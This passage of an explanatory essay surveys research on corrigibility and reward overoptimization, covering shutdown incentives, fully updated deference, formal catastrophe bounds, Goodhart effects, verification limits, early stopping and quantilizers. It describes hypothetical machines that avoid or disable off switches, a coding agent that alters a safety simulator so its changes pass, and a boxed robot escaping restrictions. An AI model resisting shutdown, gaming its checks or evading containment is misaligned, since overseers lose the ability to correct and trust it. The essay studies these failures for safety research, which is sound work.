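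Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because a faulty machine calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54, while shutting down is worth 0. Its uncertainty doesn't help either, because it is uncertain only about the person's preferences, not about its own code. If the programmers instead make the machine shut down whenever the person orders it to, the person can get an average of 0.9, because the working machines carry out the safe plan for 1 point and the faulty ones shut down for 0.

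This works only if the machine can't avoid the button. A faulty machine that finds another route to its goal will take it. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes working machines shut down too, so nobody benefits. Carey also tried giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. The machine then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase its reward, for instance by letting it use the button's parts for something else.

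Carey also found a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose. If a machine cannot distinguish two actions, one of which is shutting down, then by its own measure it will predict every order perfectly. It will pass the test and then keep taking the wrong action. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, even when its reward function is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

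### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that uncertainty will not keep a very capable machine corrigible. A machine might be considering three possible goals and believe that people know which is right. If it starts to pursue one and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, it concludes that it has picked the wrong goal. It may then prefer to shut down and let people pursue the right one if no outcome is good for both of the remaining goals.

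But the machine may do better by avoiding the shutdown, studying people until it has learned all it can, and then pursuing whatever goal the evidence favours. In the supermarket example, deferring to Anna was worth 5 when the assistant was only 60% sure. Suppose the assistant could instead disable the switch, read the family's messages for a month and reach a verdict that is wrong only 2% of the time. Doing this would be worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.02) = 5.8. So an assistant can be very uncertain and still not defer, if it can find out what people want more reliably than they can tell it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result may fail when the machine has other sources of information.

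A machine that can foresee this learning has a reason to resist shutdown before the learning happens. A developer who watches only the machine's current confidence could therefore miss the point where it stops deferring. Arbital suggests that human-level reasoning, or perhaps even less, would be enough for such foresight.

Making the machine believe that it can never resolve its uncertainty would not help. If nothing people do is evidence about the right goal, their attempt to switch the machine off isn't evidence either, so the machine would average over the possible goals and maximise the result. Some uncertainty does persist naturally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when an action is best under two different goals, seeing even a perfectly rational person choose it cannot make the machine certain which goal is right. The family's cheap coffee, for example, fits both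 thrift and taste. But a machine that could ask or investigate would not have to rely on watching such purchases.

### When a confident machine is right not to defer

One reply to Yudkowsky is that a machine is right not to defer when its confidence is justified. If the assistant's estimate of the family's wishes is more accurate than Anna's answers, her veto mostly adds mistakes. Arbital accepts a version of this argument, namely that developers could let a machine improve itself at any speed if its learning reliably led to the right values.

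The reply fails when the machine learns the wrong values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips, so asking people questions will never correct its real error. A learner with wrong assumptions about how people make mistakes has the same problem, because more data can make it more confident in the wrong values.

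It can also fail when the machine's values are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person may see that the machine's plan would be a disaster because they know a fact the machine doesn't have. For example, an assistant with a perfect model of the family's taste in food may still lack the information that Anna lost her job this morning.

Even when the reply succeeds, the benefit may be small. If the assistant is 95% confident in its plans and that confidence is justified, acting without Anna's approval gains half a point over deferring to her. If it is 95% confident but only 70% of its plans are good, acting is worth 4 points and deferring is worth 6, so acting loses 2 points. The developer would need to be more than 80% sure that the assistant's confidence is justified before letting it act alone, and even more sure if bad plans lose more points than good plans gain.

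### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that does not rely on uncertainty. The machine has five scores: for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that decrease in that order and differ enough that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval.

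Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet the paper's conditions if the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest possible breach of the reversibility rule scores −1. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting scores −1, so the choice changes the total by 14. Truthfulness can change it by at most 8, reversibility by 3 and the task by 2, for a total of 13. The assistant therefore always waits, even if it is 95% sure of its plan. Nayebi's main theorem is that in a single round, every machine that maximises such a sum waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues its task. This holds even if the person is irrational or sees different information from the machine.

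If the machine learns its scores imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation is still at most a constant times the combined error. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so a combined error of 0.01 limits the probability of a violation to 2.3%. Larger gaps reduce the constant, but they also give the deference score a larger weight, which magnifies any mistake in it.

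The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Its proof works only if the machine values each round at less than about a third of the one before, or if the designer restricts the size of the rewards. The risk can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, although *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work, emphasises that it grows only in proportion to the error. If each round counts for 30% of the one before, the bound for ten rounds includes a factor of about 73,000, so it guarantees almost nothing unless the errors are tiny.

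A corrigible machine does not necessarily benefit people. Nayebi gives the example of a person who approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutting down would be worth −1. To prove that people benefit in a single round, Nayebi assumes that they switch the machine off whenever their information suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average. To meet the first assumption, Anna would have to read the assistant's proposals carefully and understand them.

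A commenter on Nayebi's summary doubted that ranked goals would work in practice, because a machine that plans far ahead can nearly always find some tiny effect on its highest-ranked goal and so may never get to the others. Nayebi replied that the safety scores cover only the current step, and only the task score includes future steps. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that plans ahead for its task but not for safety. Nayebi considers the cost of applying the method to language models an open question.

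Approval also takes people's time. If the assistant takes 200 small actions a day and Anna needs 20 seconds to check each one, she will spend over an hour a day checking them. *The Oversight Game* studies when a machine should ask for approval if people can check only some of its actions.

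## Calculating whether a safe and useful range exists

Capability sweeps can locate the ceiling for one assistant, but they cannot show whether value learners in general have a workable range. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent with a fixed goal does worse than no agent unless its designer has supplied a very large amount of information about what people want. It also proves that a sufficiently limited agent can do better than no agent. How far these results apply to real systems depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured.

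### The designer, the agent and the environment

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward r\* gives every outcome a score from −1 to 1. An outcome is a full record of what happens, such as everything the household assistant observes in a year. The designer tells the agent something about r\*, and the agent uses this information to build a proxy reward r̂. The agent then learns how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome in the environment, and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. It learns these probabilities perfectly, so the model describes the extreme of capability.

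The goal in this model depends only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call such goals consequentialist, in contrast to goals that judge actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. The designer also has to finalize the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. In the household example, the family would have to state all its wishes before anyone knew which shops would be open or who would fall ill.

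The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the agent raises the limit. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Both changes raise the proxy reward, and together they risk a catastrophic blackout. A designer could rule out these two tricks if they foresaw them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

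### Doing nothing and pursuing a random goal

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In one, the agent knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The best average true reward that a policy can achieve under this ignorance is the contemporary value, V₀. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The robot is useless but harmless, so V₀ is roughly the value of life before anyone deploys the agent.

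An agent may instead know everything about the environment but pursue a goal unrelated to what people want. The best average true reward it can get this way is the primordial value, V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random neural network would rearrange the world to do so, and the result would probably be terrible for people. The paper therefore predicts that V̄ and σ̄ will be close to zero and V₀ will be much higher.

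Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold V†, which the designer may place anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. If V₀ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.59, even an assistant that makes life very slightly worse can count as catastrophic. The threshold also applies to an average over possible environments and wishes, so an agent can meet it and still do terrible harm in some cases.

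### How much information a safe proxy needs

Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, which is the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and *p* is the highest attainability of any outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, respectively. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits.

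Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. The divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

and dividing by *p* gives about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes.

A simple case from the paper helps explain the formula. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pursue the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, so the proxy needs to score a good outcome highest in every group. If 1% of outcomes are good, a top-scoring outcome chosen at random is good 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

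The bound is very sensitive to attainability and much less sensitive to the baseline.

| Highest attainability | Threshold | Baseline | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.7 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.5 | 0.01 | 291 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.5 | 0.001 | 498 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 0.5 | 0.01 | 291 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.29 terabytes |

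Marklund and colleagues call the required information "prohibitively large", but whether it is depends on the row of the table and on how the designer supplies the information. A choice between two menus conveys at most one bit, so conveying 291 kilobytes would take at least 2.3 million choices. At ten seconds each, these choices would take about three years of full-time work, which a company could easily divide among its staff. At an attainability of one in a trillion, the same method would take about three million years of work.

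Text is a much faster source. Developers already train language models on many terabytes of it, although only part of it is about what people want. A reward model must also be large enough to store what it learns. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' benchmark has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That is ample for the one-in-a-billion row, but the one-in-a-trillion row would require at least 146 billion parameters.

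The paper's own estimate for the coding agent is much higher. It suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case some turned out to be unattainable. But the formula depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in 100 is good, identifying a good one takes 6.6 bits, however long its full record is. With a threshold of 0.5, the divergence would reach one terabyte only if the baseline were about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. That is conceivable if the outcomes are raw recordings, since nearly all possible recordings are noise. But then many of the recordings that make sense differ only in trivial ways, and a designer wouldn't need to judge each one separately.

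### Outcomes that resemble one another

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, the assistant could not use the family's enjoyment of lasagne on Monday to predict whether they would enjoy it on Tuesday. Real learners can infer more than this, because reward models generalise from their training examples and people's values are related to one another, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of the scorpion in the bedroom.

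The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. This is far from true in a home, where the family has filled the kitchen with food it likes, so the dinners the assistant can make there are better than a random selection of possible dinners. A proxy could be safe with less information if attainable outcomes tended to be good.

Marklund and colleagues address the problem of independent rewards in Theorem 2 by sorting outcomes into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The bound keeps the same form, but *p* becomes the attainability of the most attainable cluster. A cluster is attainable if the agent can bring about at least one of its outcomes, so clustering never lowers *p* or raises the bound.

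They then argue that clustering is unlikely to help much. They suppose that similar outcomes are about equally attainable in an environment without randomness. In the extreme case, either all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable or none are, so the cluster is exactly as attainable as each outcome in it and the bound doesn't change.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes in which the family eats a hot dinner by seven, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. They differ in details such as the dish, the brand of pasta and the minute the food reaches the table. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the probability that at least one is attainable is also one in a million, and the bound is 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, that probability is 63%, and the bound is 3.7 bits.

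Real cases lie between these extremes. A power cut rules out most hot dinners at once, while a shortage of one brand of pasta rules out only a few. But the attainability of a single outcome is tiny mainly because its record contains so many details, and outcomes in the same cluster differ in those details. A competent assistant can serve some hot dinner on almost any evening.

The formula also uses only the most attainable cluster. If every environment lets the assistant switch itself off and leave the family to carry on as before, and the family values those evenings about equally, then *p* is close to 1 and the bound is about 2.3 bits. Theorem 1 can then no longer rule out a safe proxy specified in so few bits, although this doesn't prove that a designer could specify one. The conclusion that safe goals require vast amounts of information is therefore most convincing in settings where people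 cannot name any broad kind of good outcome that the agent can reliably achieve.

### Goldilocks' Law

Theorem 3 concerns an agent with limited capabilities, which starts from a base policy that picks at random among the best uninformed policies. Marklund and colleagues define this agent as the one that maximises its expected proxy reward times the optimisation pressure λ, minus the KL divergence from the base policy. The agent therefore chooses each policy with probability proportional to that policy's probability under the base policy times e^(λ × proxy reward).

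The theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, states that however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy within that limit and some pressure above zero at which the agent does better on average than V₀. It requires only that some of the uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. A little pressure then shifts the agent slightly towards better policies, because the noise is as likely to favour one policy as another.

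A toy example shows what happens as the pressure rises. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 policies that an uninformed agent cannot tell apart. 500 are good, with a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. Another 499 are plain, with a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. The last one is catastrophic, with a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 10.

| Pressure | Average proxy reward | Chance of the catastrophic policy | Average true reward |
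|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.4% | 0.501 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 1.7% | 0.490 |
| 1 | 9.28 | 92% | −0.88 |

At a pressure of 0.15, the good policies have a total weight of 500 × e^0.15 ≈ 581, the plain ones remain at 499, and the catastrophic one has a weight of e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. The average true reward is (581 × 0.6 + 499 × 0.4 − 4.5) / 1,084.5 ≈ 0.501, slightly higher than with no pressure. At a pressure of 1, the catastrophic policy's weight is about 22,000, more than all the others combined.

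A workable range exists here, but it is narrow. The average true reward peaks at a pressure of about 0.13 and falls below its starting value at about 0.23. At the peak, the assistant gains 0.003, less than 3% of what it would gain by always choosing a good policy. The theorem concerns only the average, and catastrophe is more than three times as likely at the peak as with no pressure. A family that cared mainly about avoiding disaster would prefer an assistant under no pressure.

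### What the theorem leaves out

Goldilocks' Law proves that at least one combination of proxy and optimization pressure is better than doing nothing. It doesn't show that the designer's own proxy has a workable range, how wide that range is, or how to find it.

In the toy example, the width of the range depends on how much the proxy overrates the catastrophic policy. If that policy scored 5 instead of 10, the assistant would do better than nothing up to a pressure of about 0.72, and the greatest possible gain would be more than four times as large. If it scored 34 or more, the range would be empty because any pressure would make things worse. Calculating the range requires knowing the proxy's worst error, and a designer who knew about that error would correct it.

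Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) similarly argue that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will make a general-purpose AI system's proxy diverge from its designer's intentions, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. In their view, a perfectly written goal would not remove the problem, because training never produces a system that exactly satisfies its goal. The network may be too small to represent the best solution, the data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best network.

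Their argument is a good reason to set the limit well below any estimated ceiling. But if the breaking point is unknown, a developer cannot use the argument to choose a specific limit. The argument also covers only what people can know in advance, so a developer can still look for the ceiling by experiment, as Pan and colleagues did.

Stronger assumptions about the errors make it possible to calculate part of the range. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designer trains the proxy on M comparisons between pairs of responses, and a fraction *q* of all responses is relevant to any given request. If the new policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from the base policy, the average gain in true reward is at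 most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)})

Beyond a certain point, a looser limit increases this maximum only if the designer also collects more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit of about ln(qM). If 1% of responses are relevant, 10,000 comparisons support a limit of about 4.6, and a million support about 9.2. This doubling of the limit takes 100 times as much data but raises the greatest possible gain by only 37%, from 3.26σ to 4.45σ.

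They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgment and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, which is good evidence for the rule on ordinary text responses. But the bound marks where gains must stop and doesn't show where serious harm begins. The statistical model uses a normal distribution, which makes extremely bad responses extremely rare, and it has no equivalent of the policy that scores 10 on the proxy and −1 in true value. A household could therefore follow the rule exactly and still have an assistant that turns off the complaints button.

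A proxy that no amount of optimisation could exploit would make the ceiling unnecessary, but very few proxies meet this condition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. The paper shows that when the agent can choose from all possible policies, including random mixtures of them, a proxy is unhackable only if it rates every policy the same or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. It concludes that designers must limit the available policies, limit the optimisation, or stop relying on reward maximisation.

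Limiting the set of policies can work in principle. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and corrects a companion result that a finite set of policies nearly always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true reward. For example, if the assistant can choose only among ten weekly menus, a proxy that ranks the worst menu last and the other nine equally is unhackable, because the only way to raise its score is to switch away from the worst menu, which can only help the family. The designer still has to know which menu is worst, but that requires much less information than a full account of the family's tastes.

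However, the same paper finds no such reassurance for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world. An assistant restricted to ten menus could still choose badly if it was wrong about what was in the fridge.

### Goals that change

All three theorems assume that the designer fixes the goal at the start, so they don't cover a value learner that keeps updating its proxy. This exclusion matters because most of the information required by Theorem 1 prepares the agent for situations that never arise. In the case with a million groups of outcomes, a designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would need only enough information to pick a good outcome from that group, which would reduce the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 2.33 bits.

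Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of this kind as a way to reduce the risk without giving up capability. The designer can correct the agent while watching it act, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. They leave open whether this averts catastrophe.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) warns that continual updating is not a complete solution, because the updating process can become a target. An agent trained continually on human feedback may in effect be maximising people's approval over the long term, which would give it a motive to manipulate them. Updating also works only while the agent accepts correction.

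The theorems do not directly cover most current language models either. Developers typically stop training a model and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising a reward while people use it, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that modern development methods produce, but they leave the safety of frozen systems trained on those objectives to future work.

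### Limits that a strong agent can evade

Even if a designer could calculate the right limit, the agent might get around it. Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. One premise of the argument they set out is that restrictions on what an agent can do will fail by default if the agent is powerful enough.

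They illustrate it with a powerful robot that people keep inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade someone outside to act for it, or build a second robot that the rule doesn't mention. It could rub out the chalk or damage its own cameras so it no longer sees the line. It could also do something nobody had thought of, because people don't fully understand the world in which the restriction has to work.

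This is a strong objection to boxing and to rules that a very capable agent has to obey. It has less force against stunting, since the premise doesn't apply to a system too weak to plan such an escape, but stunting is safe only while the system stays weak. The household assistant may have every reason to raise its own spending limit but lack the skill to do it.

The hypothesis allows each flawed goal to have its own dangerous level of optimisation, and some of those levels may be far beyond the reach of any system that people could build. It doesn't imply that one level is dangerous for every goal, so it leaves room for a workable range.

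Kovarik and colleagues also list features that a mathematical model needs to be informative about this argument. One way to represent the failure of restrictions is to make every constraint on the agent part of the environment, where the agent might alter it. Goldilocks' Law does not do this, because the mathematician sets the pressure λ and no policy can change it. The theorem therefore cannot show that a limit would hold, only that it would help if it did.

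### Proofs that a limit is safe

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* argues against guarantees for a different reason, claiming that no clear line separates safe capability limits from leaky ones. To draw such a line, a designer would have to work backwards from good outcomes to the actions that produce them. But physics cannot predict even some simple systems far ahead, such as three bodies attracting one another by gravity, and the sciences of human behaviour are much less reliable.

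The paper also proves that no single automatic procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it always follows a given set of rules. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out general tests of this kind for what programs do. But a developer doesn't need to check every possible agent. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* accepts that people can prove particular agents safe by hand, which is trivial if the agent does nothing. It also limits its claims to certainty about general AI and allows that the same methods may be useful for narrow systems.

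In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, and forcing every system to stop after a fixed number of steps. If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed length, a checker can in principle try every input, but in practice this is feasible only for tiny inputs. There are 2⁹⁶ possible 12-character messages at eight bits per character, and checking a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

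Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter in which a judge program examines each output and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless one. The guarantee takes away some capability, since the system has to stop on time and loses any useful output that the judge wrongly rejects. It also depends entirely on the judge, and Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a program that recognises acceptable outputs. The designer of a value learner has no such program.

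Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one finite system at one moment is not enough if the system can change itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that automatic certificates can remain valid only for systems that have stopped changing in any way that affects their behaviour, and he regards such systems as narrow AI. Using a second general AI to inspect the first doesn't help, because the second would itself need inspecting.

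A value learner that updates its goal avoids needing the enormous amount of information that Theorem 1 requires, but every update can invalidate an earlier proof of safety. If this argument is right, a family could have an assistant that keeps learning or one whose proof of safety stays valid, but not both.

The conflict is less severe if the certificate covers only a part of the system that never changes. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* describes a filter that sits between the agent and the outside world and blocks any action that breaks the rules, similar to the one that Melo and colleagues propose. Engineers would have to verify the filter only once, because it stays the same however much the agent learns. The assistant could keep learning about dinners for years while the filter blocked every order that listed nuts among the ingredients. The developer would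 still have to stop the assistant from tampering with the filter. The filter also can't guarantee outcomes, because it controls only the assistant's actions. It can ensure that the assistant never orders food labelled as containing nuts, but not that the labels are right.

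## Limiting how hard the system optimises

Besides filtering out particular actions, a developer can limit how strongly the assistant pursues its proxy reward overall. Marklund and colleagues proved Goldilocks' Law, which shows that some optimisation pressure can help but doesn't specify how much is too much for a given system. To set a limit, a developer chooses a base policy, a measure of how far the assistant has moved from it, and a budget, which is the greatest distance allowed. The developer also needs an estimate of the true reward that doesn't come from the proxy, to tell whether the budget is too loose.

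For the household assistant, the base policy could be a language model that imitates how ordinary families plan their week. The measure could be KL divergence, and the independent estimate could be the family's ratings of the dinners they ate.

### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as the distance grows. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

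They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself through many small updates. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

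Best of n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Here *a* sets how quickly the score rises at first, and *b* sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The two methods have different values of *a* and *b*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, the proxy picked a sponge. With 100, it picked a rambling answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore also an imperfect measure of what people want, and the curves don't include its errors.

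### Where the peak lies

The best budget is at the top of the curve, where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the maximum gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

The paper plots its coefficients but doesn't list their values, so this example uses a = 1 and b = 0.25. The assistant draws menus from the base policy and chooses the one with the highest proxy reward.

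| Menus searched | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Searching four menus already gives almost two-thirds of the greatest possible gain. Searching a million gives less than searching four.

Under reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, so the gain peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where it equals *bd*. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.24, the gain peaks at 1.08 when *d* = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20. If *b* is 0.20 instead, the peak moves to a divergence of about 55, so a small error in estimating *b* can lead to a very different budget.

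Guessing the budget too low is safer than guessing too high. If the right budget is 55 and the developer stops at 20, the assistant loses 9% of the possible gain, but it loses 18% if the right budget is 20 and the developer continues to 55.

A limit on KL divergence set for one method doesn't carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. They also point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially, and that a large change may be unrelated to the reward.

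### Larger models and newer ones

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their peaks were higher and came later. In the menu example, reducing *b* from 0.25 to 0.20 would raise the largest gain from 1.00 to 1.25 and the best number of menus to search from 147 to about 1,400. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

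The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This gives some reason to think that a budget set for one policy can still work for a larger one, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also warn that the curves may no longer hold once systems are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

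The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's preferences in one step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such declines to several behaviours that build up together, including padding, flattery and made-up reasoning.

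*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied newer reward models that are themselves language models. Each one compares two stories and picks the better one, either immediately or after reasoning. Reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were used to train story-writing policies, and a 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings. Increasing the reward model's size generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

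The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained better policies. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning may not explain these results.

The point at which training stops can matter a lot. In one experiment, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later version. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size ended at 542, so the reasoning judge was the better choice only if training stopped in time.

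The amount of preference data still matters when the data are poor. Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed a third of their 300,000 labels. The greatest gain still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the fit was slightly worse.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending the optimisation before the true reward falls. The developer saves a copy of the policy at regular intervals, has people rate what each copy does, and keeps the best one. A more common method is a penalty that lowers the proxy reward in proportion to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The policy stopped closer to where it started, but scored no higher at that distance than a policy trained without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

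Early stopping needs enough ratings to detect the decline. If the family's ratings of individual dinners have a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing two copies of the assistant with 20 ratings each gives a standard error of 0.63 for the difference between their averages. A real drop of half a point would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 128 ratings each, the standard error is 0.25 and the drop would usually be visible. The developer should also collect new ratings for the chosen copy, because the best of many noisy averages is probably an overestimate.

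A developer can also pause optimisation to collect new preferences and retrain the proxy. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up across rounds, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the optimisation into *k* rounds adds b × d × ln k to the gain. With b = 0.24 and d = 4.48, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.08 to 2.57. This estimate is optimistic because the gain would grow without limit as rounds were added, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail at some point.

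Watching for a decline works when the decline is gradual, but some of the agents Pan and colleagues studied changed their behaviour suddenly. Also, a disaster that happens once in 1,000 dinners may not show up in an average over 128. For rare harms, a developer needs a limit that doesn't depend on someone seeing the harm first.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced. Her example is a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of always taking the highest-ranked action. With *q* = 0.1, the assistant could draw 1,000 menus from the base policy, rank them by proxy reward and choose one of the best 100 at random.

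Taylor's bound says that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the main step. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action *a*, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The top fraction has a total probability of *q*, so restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of each action inside it by 1/q. Actions outside it get a probability of zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. For every action, then,

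Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that the proxy overlooks, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The proof does not depend on how the proxy ranks the actions, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is.

We assume that in one week out of 10,000 the base policy serves nuts to the child who can't eat them, and that this loses 1,000 points. For the last column of the table, we also assume that proxy rewards under the base policy follow a normal distribution.

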